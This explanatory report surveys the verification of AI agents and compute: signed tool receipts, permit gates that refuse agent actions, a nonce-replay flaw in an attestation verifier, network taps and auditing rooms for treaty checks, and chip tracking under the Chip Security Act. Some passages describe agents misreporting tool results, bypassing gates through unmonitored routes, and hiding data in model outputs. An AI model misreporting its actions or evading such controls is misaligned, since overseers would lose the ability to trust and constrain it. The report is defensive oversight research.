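Signed receipts can reveal when an honest operator's agent misreports the results of its tools. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool result and compares it with the model's answer to the user. If the answer reports five search results but the receipt records three, the software flags the mismatch.

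### Receipts from the service that receives the call

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the signing key to the service that the agent calls. In the shop's case, the payment company would sign for the refund. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt without that company's key. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed file that contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent cannot substitute another key without invalidating the token's signature.
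2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and signs it.
4. It sends the receipt to a public log that cannot drop or change old entries unnoticed.
5. The owner searches the log using a hash of the token, then checks and decrypts the receipts.

Receipts take little computing time to create and check. On an Apple laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds of processing and checking one took about 0.28. A receipt was 467 bytes long, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these figures exclude the time needed to send receipts over a network. A service could send them after replying to the agent.

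The design also limits the damage from a stolen signing key. A thief can write any date on a forged receipt but cannot change when the log accepted it, so owners reject receipts that the log accepted after the service cancelled the key. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) describes another receipt format and states that the format alone cannot distinguish old genuine receipts from backdated forgeries.

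The owner may still be unable to detect missing receipts. If the agent acts without calling a participating service, the owner sees an empty log and cannot tell whether the agent was idle. The log's keeper could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests sending receipts to several independent logs, or having the owner download a whole log and search it. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign false receipts, although a real action involving several services should leave a receipt from each.

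The bigger obstacle is that services have no particular reason to take part. Figuera says that no one has adopted Sello. He compares it with seven other systems and lists it as the only one in which the receiver signs, but he also writes that in one of the seven, Signet, the server signs its responses with its own key.

### Receipts bound to a hardware attestation

A payment company can confirm that it received a refund request but not which model sent it. To address this, Sokolov proposes including a hash of the action's outcome in a fresh hardware attestation. He would give two verdicts. The agent's record determines whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the hardware evidence determines whether the machine's state is attested, contested or expired. The most informative combination is "authorised, contested", where the refund looks properly approved but the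 machine was not in the state its operator claimed.

Sokolov's earlier experiment used a simple substitute for a verifier. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) repeated it with Veraison, an open-source verifier that serves as a reference for other developers. Veraison accepted good evidence and rejected evidence with a swapped outcome or a single altered byte, but it accepted an old answer that Sokolov replayed in a new session.

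The part of Veraison that handles TPM evidence never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one it had issued. Its final report still repeated the session's nonce, which made it look as though the check had been done. An attacker who captured one valid response from a machine could therefore reuse it after the machine had changed. Sokolov found the same omission in the source code of Veraison's other TPM module. The three modules he examined for other kinds of hardware all made the comparison.

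Sokolov's fix makes the nonce available to Veraison's policy rules and adds a rule that compares the two. With the fix, the same evidence passed in its own session and failed when replayed. Sokolov reported the flaw on 28 June 2026, and in July a contributor submitted a code change that a maintainer approved. That change makes the nonce available and adds replay tests, but does not include the comparison rule.

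The TPM in these tests was again simulated in software, but the flaw was in the verifier, so a real chip would not have prevented it. None of Sokolov's tests covers an operator who leaves an action out of the record.

### Gates that refuse actions without a permit

A receipt records an action after it happens, so it cannot stop an agent from issuing a refund or sending an email. A gate checks each tool call before it takes effect and blocks any call that lacks permission.

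In AARM, Errico's specification, the gate first applies fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting the main database. It then checks what the agent has already done in the session. Reading customer records and emailing a business partner may each be acceptable, but an agent that sends the email right after reading the records may be leaking data. The gate can allow the call, refuse it, change its parameters, refer it to a person, or hold it until more information arrives. It signs a receipt in every case, including refusals.

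AARM forbids any mode in which calls go through without a policy check, so a crashed gate blocks the agent's work. Calls on hold fail by default when time runs out. The specification is less strict about agents that run on a vendor's own servers. The vendor must let customers choose to refuse calls when the policy service doesn't respond, but the specification also describes this behaviour as configurable. A vendor could read that as permission to offer a setting that lets those calls through, which the general rule prohibits.

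The gate's location determines what it can see and how easily an agent can avoid it:

| Location | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Agent code needs little change | Misses direct web requests, shell commands and local files |
| Inside the agent's software | Sees the user's request and the full session | Easier to bypass |
| Core of the operating system | Very hard to bypass | Cannot tell what an action means |
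| Vendor's servers | Works for agents that customers don't host | Customers must trust the vendor to send every call through it |

Errico recommends combining several of the four designs. A gate in the operating system could block known dangerous destinations even if the agent got past the gateway, though on its own it would not meet AARM's requirements. All four assume that the gate, its keys, the operating system and the hardware are trustworthy.

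Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, would protect the gate with hardware and check each action twice. For the shop's refund, the process would be:

1. The agent's software describes the proposed refund, including the tool, amount, destination, purpose and expiry time. Nothing happens yet.
2. A protected component, such as a TEE, checks the description against the policy and records its decision.
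3. If the refund passes, the component issues a permit that contains a hash of the description and works only at the payment interface.
4. Just before the money moves, the payment interface checks the permit, confirms that nobody has revoked it, and marks it as used.

If an attacker changes a $50 refund to $5,000 after approval, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. A stolen copy of the permit is useless without a separate key. The interface also has to refuse the payment if it cannot complete a check, for example because the network is down.

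Das published sample code that passes all 58 of its tests. In one test, 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same permit produced only one success. The two checks together took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, excluding network delays. But the code is ordinary Python without hardware protection, and it represents the hardware attestation as a yes-or-no input, so the tests show that the logic works but not that hardware can enforce it.

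Das acknowledges that software cannot prove it covers every route to an action. If the agent can also issue refunds through a web browser or a direct connection to the payment company, the operator has to add a check to that route or close it. A crash between marking the permit as used and sending the payment could leave the shop unsure whether the refund went through.

#### Drafts and sales claims

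Das's proposal and Farley's receipt format are both individual Internet-Drafts, which are one person's submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not standards. Such drafts expire within six months unless someone updates them, and under their standard notice they should be cited only as "work in progress". *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, another draft that combines permits with receipts, has already expired. AIMS is further along because it belongs to a working group, but Zhao stresses that it too is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Das also has patent applications pending on parts of his design, which could affect who is willing to adopt it.

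Some companies already claim to sell such gates. Zerocopy Systems' *The Trust Layer Between AI Agents and Capital* advertises a "hardware kill switch" for agents that handle money and a cryptographic proof for every action. The company says the AI cannot bypass the switch, but none of these claims have been verified. It also says the switch works where transactions are signed, so the switch could stop only actions that need that signature. An agent with another account or credential could keep acting.

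### What "allowed" means in a receipt

Suppose the customer who got the $400 refund had lied about the order. The refund was under the $500 limit, so the gate allowed it, and every signature and hash is valid. The receipt proves that the gate approved the refund under version 3 of the policy, but the shop has paid a fraudster. *AI Attestation Receipts* says that its receipts do not certify that a decision was correct, safe or lawful.

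The signature proves only that the gate recorded "allowed". To confirm that the gate applied the policy correctly, an auditor must rerun the check with the policy's text and the original arguments. *Mandato* helps by recording the result of each test within a decision. Rerunning the check is straightforward for a spending limit but much harder for a rule such as "disclose no identifying information", which Zhao counts among the things that records cannot settle.

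A correctly applied policy can also have gaps. If one fraudster used ten accounts to get ten refunds of $400, each refund would be within the limit, but the shop would lose $4,000. A gate that tracks earlier actions could detect the pattern, but only if the records connect the accounts and someone has written a rule for it. AARM treats the policy and the process of writing it as trusted, so it does not protect against a badly chosen rule.

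Asking a person to approve each refund adds less assurance than it seems to. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and that people who face too many requests start approving them without thinking. A signed approval shows that someone used the approver's account but, as Zhao points out, not what the approver understood.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that the agent prove, before taking selected actions, that each one meets a condition written in formal logic. This would remove doubts about whether the gate had applied the condition correctly. But someone would still have to express "the customer is owed this money" as a formula and supply true facts about the order, since a valid proof based on a false delivery record would allow the same bad refund.

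Receipts are more useful after someone discovers the fraud. The shop can find the rule that let the refund through, look up every other refund approved under it, and show its bank or insurer that nobody has altered the list since.

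## Network taps in data centres

The shop could check its agent's receipts against the payment company's statement, but a government that doubts a rival's account of its AI work has no neutral company to ask. It will also not accept records signed by chips that the rival may have designed or made. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead proposes collecting evidence with network taps, which are devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data centre's cables. Each state would have taps in the other's data centres, so neither would have to trust chips made by the other.

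Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. His paper, dated 23 June 2026, is a working draft, and nobody has built the full system. Cankaya says he makes firm claims in the draft so that specialists will point out his mistakes, and he calls his account of possible attackers under-developed.

### Trusting glass instead of chips

In the draft, the prover is the state that owns the data centre, and the verifier is the state that checks the prover's claims. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the prover wants to break the rules in secret, with help from its domestic companies, and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's models and data.

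Cankaya advises researchers to stop prioritising processors that rival states could both trust, which flexHEG would need. Researchers have shown that a chip maker can hide a malicious change by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuitry. Cankaya says nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

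Under his plan, each side relies on its own chips, and the two sides share only parts simple enough to inspect. The most important is the optical splitter, in which fused glass fibres divide a beam of light so that two parties receive the same signal. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope. One-way links have a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end.

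### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot that runs in a monitored data centre.

1. The question reaches a group of a few hundred AI chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way, mixed in with all the other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets and signs the hashes. It does not separate one user's question from the next.
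3. The signed hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into an auditing room inside the prover's data centre. The room is air-gapped, meaning that it has no network connection apart from a few controlled optical links.
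6. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the model's weights and the details needed to repeat the calculation. At least three sets of computers, trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party respectively, check the traffic against the hashes. They then run the model again and test whether the work was allowed.
7. If the computers agree, the room releases a short answer in a format fixed beforehand, and both states see it.

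The prover commits itself at the third step, when the verifier receives the hashes. After that, the prover cannot replace a forbidden question with a harmless one, because the replacement would have a different hash. A prover that cannot produce the traffic fails the audit. If the recalculated answer differs from the recorded one, the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ from each other, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

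Even a failed audit can leak information. The verifier could program its computer to disagree on purpose, and whether it agreed would reveal one bit about the prover's secrets. The two states therefore need to set a limit on such failures in advance.

### Why the taps are simple and the auditing room is not

A tap has to process all the traffic at full speed, and it serves one state while sitting in the other's building. Updatable software could be hacked, and the prover would have reason to fear that an update might turn the tap into a spying device. Cankaya therefore wants fixed circuits that do little more than hash packets. But the hashes split files at arbitrary points, so the verifier has to challenge a long enough run of hashes to capture a whole file, or use the manifest to find one. The prover can write the manifest itself because it is checked in the auditing room.

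Judging the traffic takes far more complicated software than recording it, because the rules will change and deciding whether a conversation breaks one may require another AI model. The software will have flaws, but it handles only a small sample of the traffic, in a room that might hold just three racks of computers. Recording the traffic separately from judging it also lets the verifier recheck old traffic with better tests, so a cheater has to fool future software as well as today's.

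The prover also needs protection from the tap, because the tap could signal to the verifier through the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover's equipment receives the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes have not changed on the way.

### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

A cheating prover could run forbidden work and hide the results in permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would clean a data centre's traffic as well as hash it. The gateway would put random numbers in the packet header fields that a sender can fill more or less freely. To prevent either state from choosing these numbers, each side's device commits to a value before either reveals one, and the gateway combines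 the two. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry little information.

The AI model's answers offer more room for hidden messages. Rerunning a model often gives slightly different results, so an auditor may have to accept small mismatches, and a cheater can encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

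200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, leaking a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) would take about 2.3 days. The estimate assumes that the chips work at full capacity and that the cheater controls every answer. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that auditors need not accept any mismatch. Most of the variation comes from rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on things the prover can record: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was split between chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. If the model picks its words at random, the prover also has to record the starting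 value of the random number generator.

To test the idea, Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. For one part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Some compressed models were an exception because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The test covered only inference.

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition requires all the software in the data centre to cooperate, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

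### A cheater who has to stay hidden

It may seem that a system like this would have to block every possible attack by a capable state. Cankaya argues that it does not, because a state that breaks a treaty in secret wants to remain in the treaty. He borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary does not cheat if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

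Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 units to a government, which would lose 100 if the run were exposed, because its rivals would resume their own programmes and impose sanctions. A chance of detection above 10 per cent is then enough to deter it. Several imperfect checks can be enough, because the cheater has to evade every one of them.

Disabling a tap would not help the cheater, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The cheater would have to make the tap produce false hashes that could pass an audit years later. But the cheater could practise secretly on copies of the equipment and attack only once it had a reliable method.

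The inequality gives no protection against a government that does not mind being caught, or that expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone can punish it. Another reader pointed out that it also does not cover a misaligned AI model run by an honest prover. The risk of being caught may not deter the model, and its harmful answers would pass both the hash check and the recalculation because the model did produce them. Only the test of whether the work was allowed could reveal the problem.

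### How many samples are enough

If a fraction p of the recorded jobs break the rules and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1 per cent of jobs are forbidden, p is 0.001. The chance that a sample of 1,000 jobs includes at least one forbidden job is then 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. For a sample of 5,000, it is 99.3 per cent. These chances do not depend on how many jobs the data centre runs, as long as that number is much larger than the sample.

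The formula assumes that the taps recorded every job and that the test recognises every violation it meets. If the test misses half of the violations, the effective value of p falls to 0.0005:

| Random samples | Test recognises every violation | Test recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 77.7% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

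Jobs that never passed through a tap have no hash, so no number of samples will find them.

Checking this many jobs is practical for inference. Based on Cankaya's figures, about 30 server processors could recheck 3,200 answers a day from a large model, even though imitating the rounding makes the work at least ten times slower.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the proposal that Cankaya reviewed, gives a rule of thumb. If n random checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/n of the traffic is forbidden. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03 per cent. According to the article, cheating is then almost impossible to hide.

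That is too optimistic for violations that need little computing. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 170 million requests a day, so 0.1 per cent is 170,000 requests. Suppose a government wanted only 1,000 forbidden answers, perhaps for work on a weapon, and got them all in one day. Five thousand random samples from that day would have a 2.9 per cent chance of catching it. Random sampling is much better at finding large, continuing violations. The verifier can improve its chances by using the manifest to choose suspicious jobs, but a cheater who expects this will give the forbidden jobs innocent labels.

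### False alarms, errors and malice

Tests of what a conversation was about will also flag some innocent conversations. If a test wrongly flags one job in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 jobs will produce about five false alarms even when the prover is honest. If the prover broke the rules in one job in 1,000, the test would also flag about five real violations. The verifier would then have to work out which of the roughly ten flagged jobs were violations.

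The reader who had objected to exact repetition also argued that false alarms undermine deterrence, because a cheater could keep its violations rare enough to pass for errors until the verifier got used to dismissing them. A rule that a computer can check exactly, such as a list of approved models, would cause fewer false alarms. But Cankaya thinks the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose is the hardest violation to detect, and a list of models would not reveal it.

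A mismatch in the recalculation is also ambiguous, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, the auditing software may have mishandled an unusual case, or the prover may have cheated. The prover can cheat with little risk if the verifier accepts every excuse, but the treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on unclear technical evidence. He wants the two states to test the system for common faults and to agree on an investigation procedure that always ends in a finding of error or malice, but the draft does not describe that procedure.

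*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, suggests some steps the verifier could take, in rising order of severity: ask for an explanation, investigate the incident, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, ask for a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose partial penalties. It may be unclear whether a company acted alone or with its government's approval. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report would count against them. This would help only where the government could reasonably have noticed the violation first.

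### Work that never crosses the tap

The largest gap is that an undeclared data centre would have no taps. When a reader said the plan needed a trusted way to track chips, Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as a separate, mostly political problem.

Hidden work could also happen inside a monitored building. The taps record what goes in and out, so they can make it hard to remove the results, but they do not directly show what the chips compute. A cheater might send a short result out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that jamming and power filters could limit such channels to less than about a thousand bits a second, and that eliminating them completely would be much harder. Nobody knows how much useful hidden work a state could do with so little communication.

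Measuring power consumption could also help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training disguised as inference, because the repeated steps of training give power consumption a regular rhythm. Over a long run, the method caught most disguised training within a day. The only disguise that weakened it was varying the real amount of work in each step. This result is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's earlier view of power readings, although the method detects only one kind of training and does not identify the model.

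The verifier could also fill a chip's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Prompt, correct answers would show that the data were in memory, leaving no room for a hidden program. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the group's disks would take hours.

Declared training is harder to audit than inference. Chips exchange far more data during training, so the taps would need to surround the whole cluster or sample very fast internal links. Repeating a piece of training would typically mean taking over the entire data centre and rerunning that piece from the last saved version of the model. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until better methods exist.

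### Guards and inspectors

The design needs less trust in chips than flexHEG does, but it relies heavily on people to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps and nobody carries in a hidden transmitter. Cankaya proposes that guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the wiring of the taps, the outer perimeter and any suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would also make random checks of the splitters, the seals and the origin of each device. He does not expect tamper-evident seals to be enough against the most capable states in the near future.

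The auditing room needs the strictest security, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights and customer data there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. Putting a room in every data centre creates many places to guard. Sharing a few rooms between data centres would reduce that number, but the prover would have to move its secrets between sites.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it, might eventually replace the room. One system takes 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, that would be enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028 per cent of requests. However, these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce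 an AI chip's exact rounding for a full-sized model.

### The second of six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of an AI treaty into six layers, each meant to provide separate evidence:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chips, such as workload certificates | Current features are probably hackable, and repairs could mean replacing millions of chips |
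| Network taps | Intercepted data, compared with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, compared with the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
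| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Hard for third parties to check |

Cankaya's design and flexHEG both belong to the second layer. Baker and colleagues describe tapping the data that chips exchange. Cankaya prefers to tap the links to the outside world, which carry less traffic and contain readable questions and answers.

A complete verification layer must confirm that declared work happened as claimed, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Cankaya's system addresses the first three. To find hidden data centres, states would need intelligence agencies, whistleblowers or a register of chips. Staff could also report a secret cable that inspectors had missed.

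The taps cannot interrupt a forbidden job. They record its traffic at full speed like any other, and the verifier may not sample it until weeks after the job has finished. Preventing the next one requires a separate measure, such as withholding the chips' licences or threatening sanctions, and Cankaya notes that deterrence works only if the consequences arrive in time.

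## Chip tracking, stop functions and logs in law

Network taps cannot find an undeclared data centre, so a plan like Cankaya's also needs some way to track chips. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, may soon require tracking for AI chips sold abroad. It would help officials locate a chip but would not give them a way to turn it off.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, first in the Senate (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) and a week later in the House (U.S. House, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. A scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer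 in Singapore, gave their efforts momentum in November 2026. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed on suspicion of smuggling chips to China, while the company says it complies with export law.

On 4 December 2026, the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. For the Act to become law, Congress still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

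The sponsors' main argument is that smugglers are getting around the existing export rules. Asianet Newsable reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, makes this case. His committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its AI model with restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In the House version of May 2025, the sponsors add that better detection of smuggling could allow the United States to relax other export rules, so that more countries could receive larger shipments.

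### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered a full version of it in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's defence bill. The final wording may differ, because lawmakers circulated revised drafts in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country that the department names. The department could choose from these options:

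- regular audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- regular statements by a US company, or by another organisation the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks by signal, or "pings", using a trusted server and secure software or firmware
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips

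In the bill, "attestations" are company statements, unrelated to the hardware procedure of the same name. The department could meet its obligations under the bill without any chip sending a signal or signing anything. It could also set different requirements for different regions and customers.

Under a separate clause, the bill does not direct the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area.) It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The clause is weaker than a ban because it leaves the department's other export powers unchanged.

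The bill has become slower and less demanding since its introduction. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, compares the version of May 2025 with the one that the committee approved. The June amendment loosens one more requirement:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
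| Rule on reporting chips that fail a check | Mandatory, in 180 days | Mandatory, in 1 year | Optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms the department judges appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The department would have up to two years after the assessment to require stronger mechanisms, so these might arrive four years after the law is enacted. The June text also lets the department waive any requirement that unduly burdens American competitiveness if its other export powers have not solved the problem.

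Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. A company that had sold some of its chips to a smuggler might borrow replacements for the audit. An auditor could catch this by checking serial numbers or having each chip sign a nonce.

The bill also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and current user. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because it could later help verify compliance with a treaty on AI. Even a complete register of exported chips would leave out those inside the United States, which the bill does not cover.

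### How a signal's delay limits a chip's location

A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server in a known place. In a secure version, the server sends a nonce, and the chip signs it with its private key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

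If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the limit over fibre is about 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer if a smuggler might use radio links, because radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed.

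Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. The coast of Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

An answer after 30 milliseconds is much less useful, because the chip could then be up to 4,500 kilometres from the server. A circle of that size around Singapore includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai. A chip in Malaysia could be that slow simply because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. Whoever runs the checks therefore needs servers near the permitted sites. Using several servers also helps, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

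In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Joseph Hoefer objects that owners can easily disable pings or route them through other computers. Rerouting would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but it works less well against a timed, signed answer. If a computer in Singapore passed the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra journey would make the answer late. The Singapore computer could answer in time only if it had a copy of the chip's private key. A ping check, like every other signed record, therefore depends on how well the chip protects that key.

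### A chip that does not answer

A chip that doesn't answer a ping may have been smuggled into China, but it may also be broken, switched off, in storage or behind a firewall. Some customers keep their data centres off the internet for security. The June text therefore allows "reasonable time" to repair a mechanism before any duty to report the failure would apply.

The checks are more informative for a large group of chips. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and 9,700 respond from the right area, inspectors have only 300 serial numbers to look for. They can ask to see those chips, and a failure to produce them would be much better evidence than the missing signals.

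Under the bill's ping option, a chip would signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Smugglers could avoid this by keeping stolen chips offline. The authorities would notice the missing signals but would not learn where the chips had gone. Infobae notes that the authorities also could not disable the chips, even after establishing that someone had diverted them.

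Even a good answer shows only where the chip was at that moment, and someone could move it afterwards. It does not reveal who is using the chip, as Hoefer points out. A chip in Singapore might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China.

Chinese companies can rent foreign chips over the internet without importing any. The Commerce Department addressed this in a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Some overseas data centres now need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). To enforce the rule, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are, which a location check cannot show.

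### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also argued in a letter that companies should validate the technology at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replied that companies cannot test tracking on a global scale while they oppose deploying it. It added that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia had described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

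There is a real difference between a prototype and a system that works for hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries. But the industry's objection is stronger against a universal ping requirement than against the bill as written, because the June text limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and it allows audits instead of pings.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia was less doubtful in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

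In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how it works. A program on each server collects readings about the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. It works without this attestation on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

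On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers would use the software to show US officials where their chips are, and Nvidia would also inspect sites in person. The company said this would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

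The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that Nvidia's system can catch smugglers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who do not comply. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes using signal delays to check locations, but TecnoAndroid writes that Nvidia has not said how it will verify locations during audits.

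The program also runs on the customer's own server. A customer who wanted to hide a diversion could remove the program, which Nvidia would notice, or try to feed it false readings. Faking the readings would be easier on Hopper chips, where attestation does not back them up.

### What it would cost

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, compared the bill's options and concluded that pings were the cheapest, according to Infobae. Infobae also cites MIT Technology Review's view that pings are the hardest option to evade. This weakens the case for relying on audits alone, which require people to travel to data centres and count chips.

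*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the cost to the government at $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 each a year.

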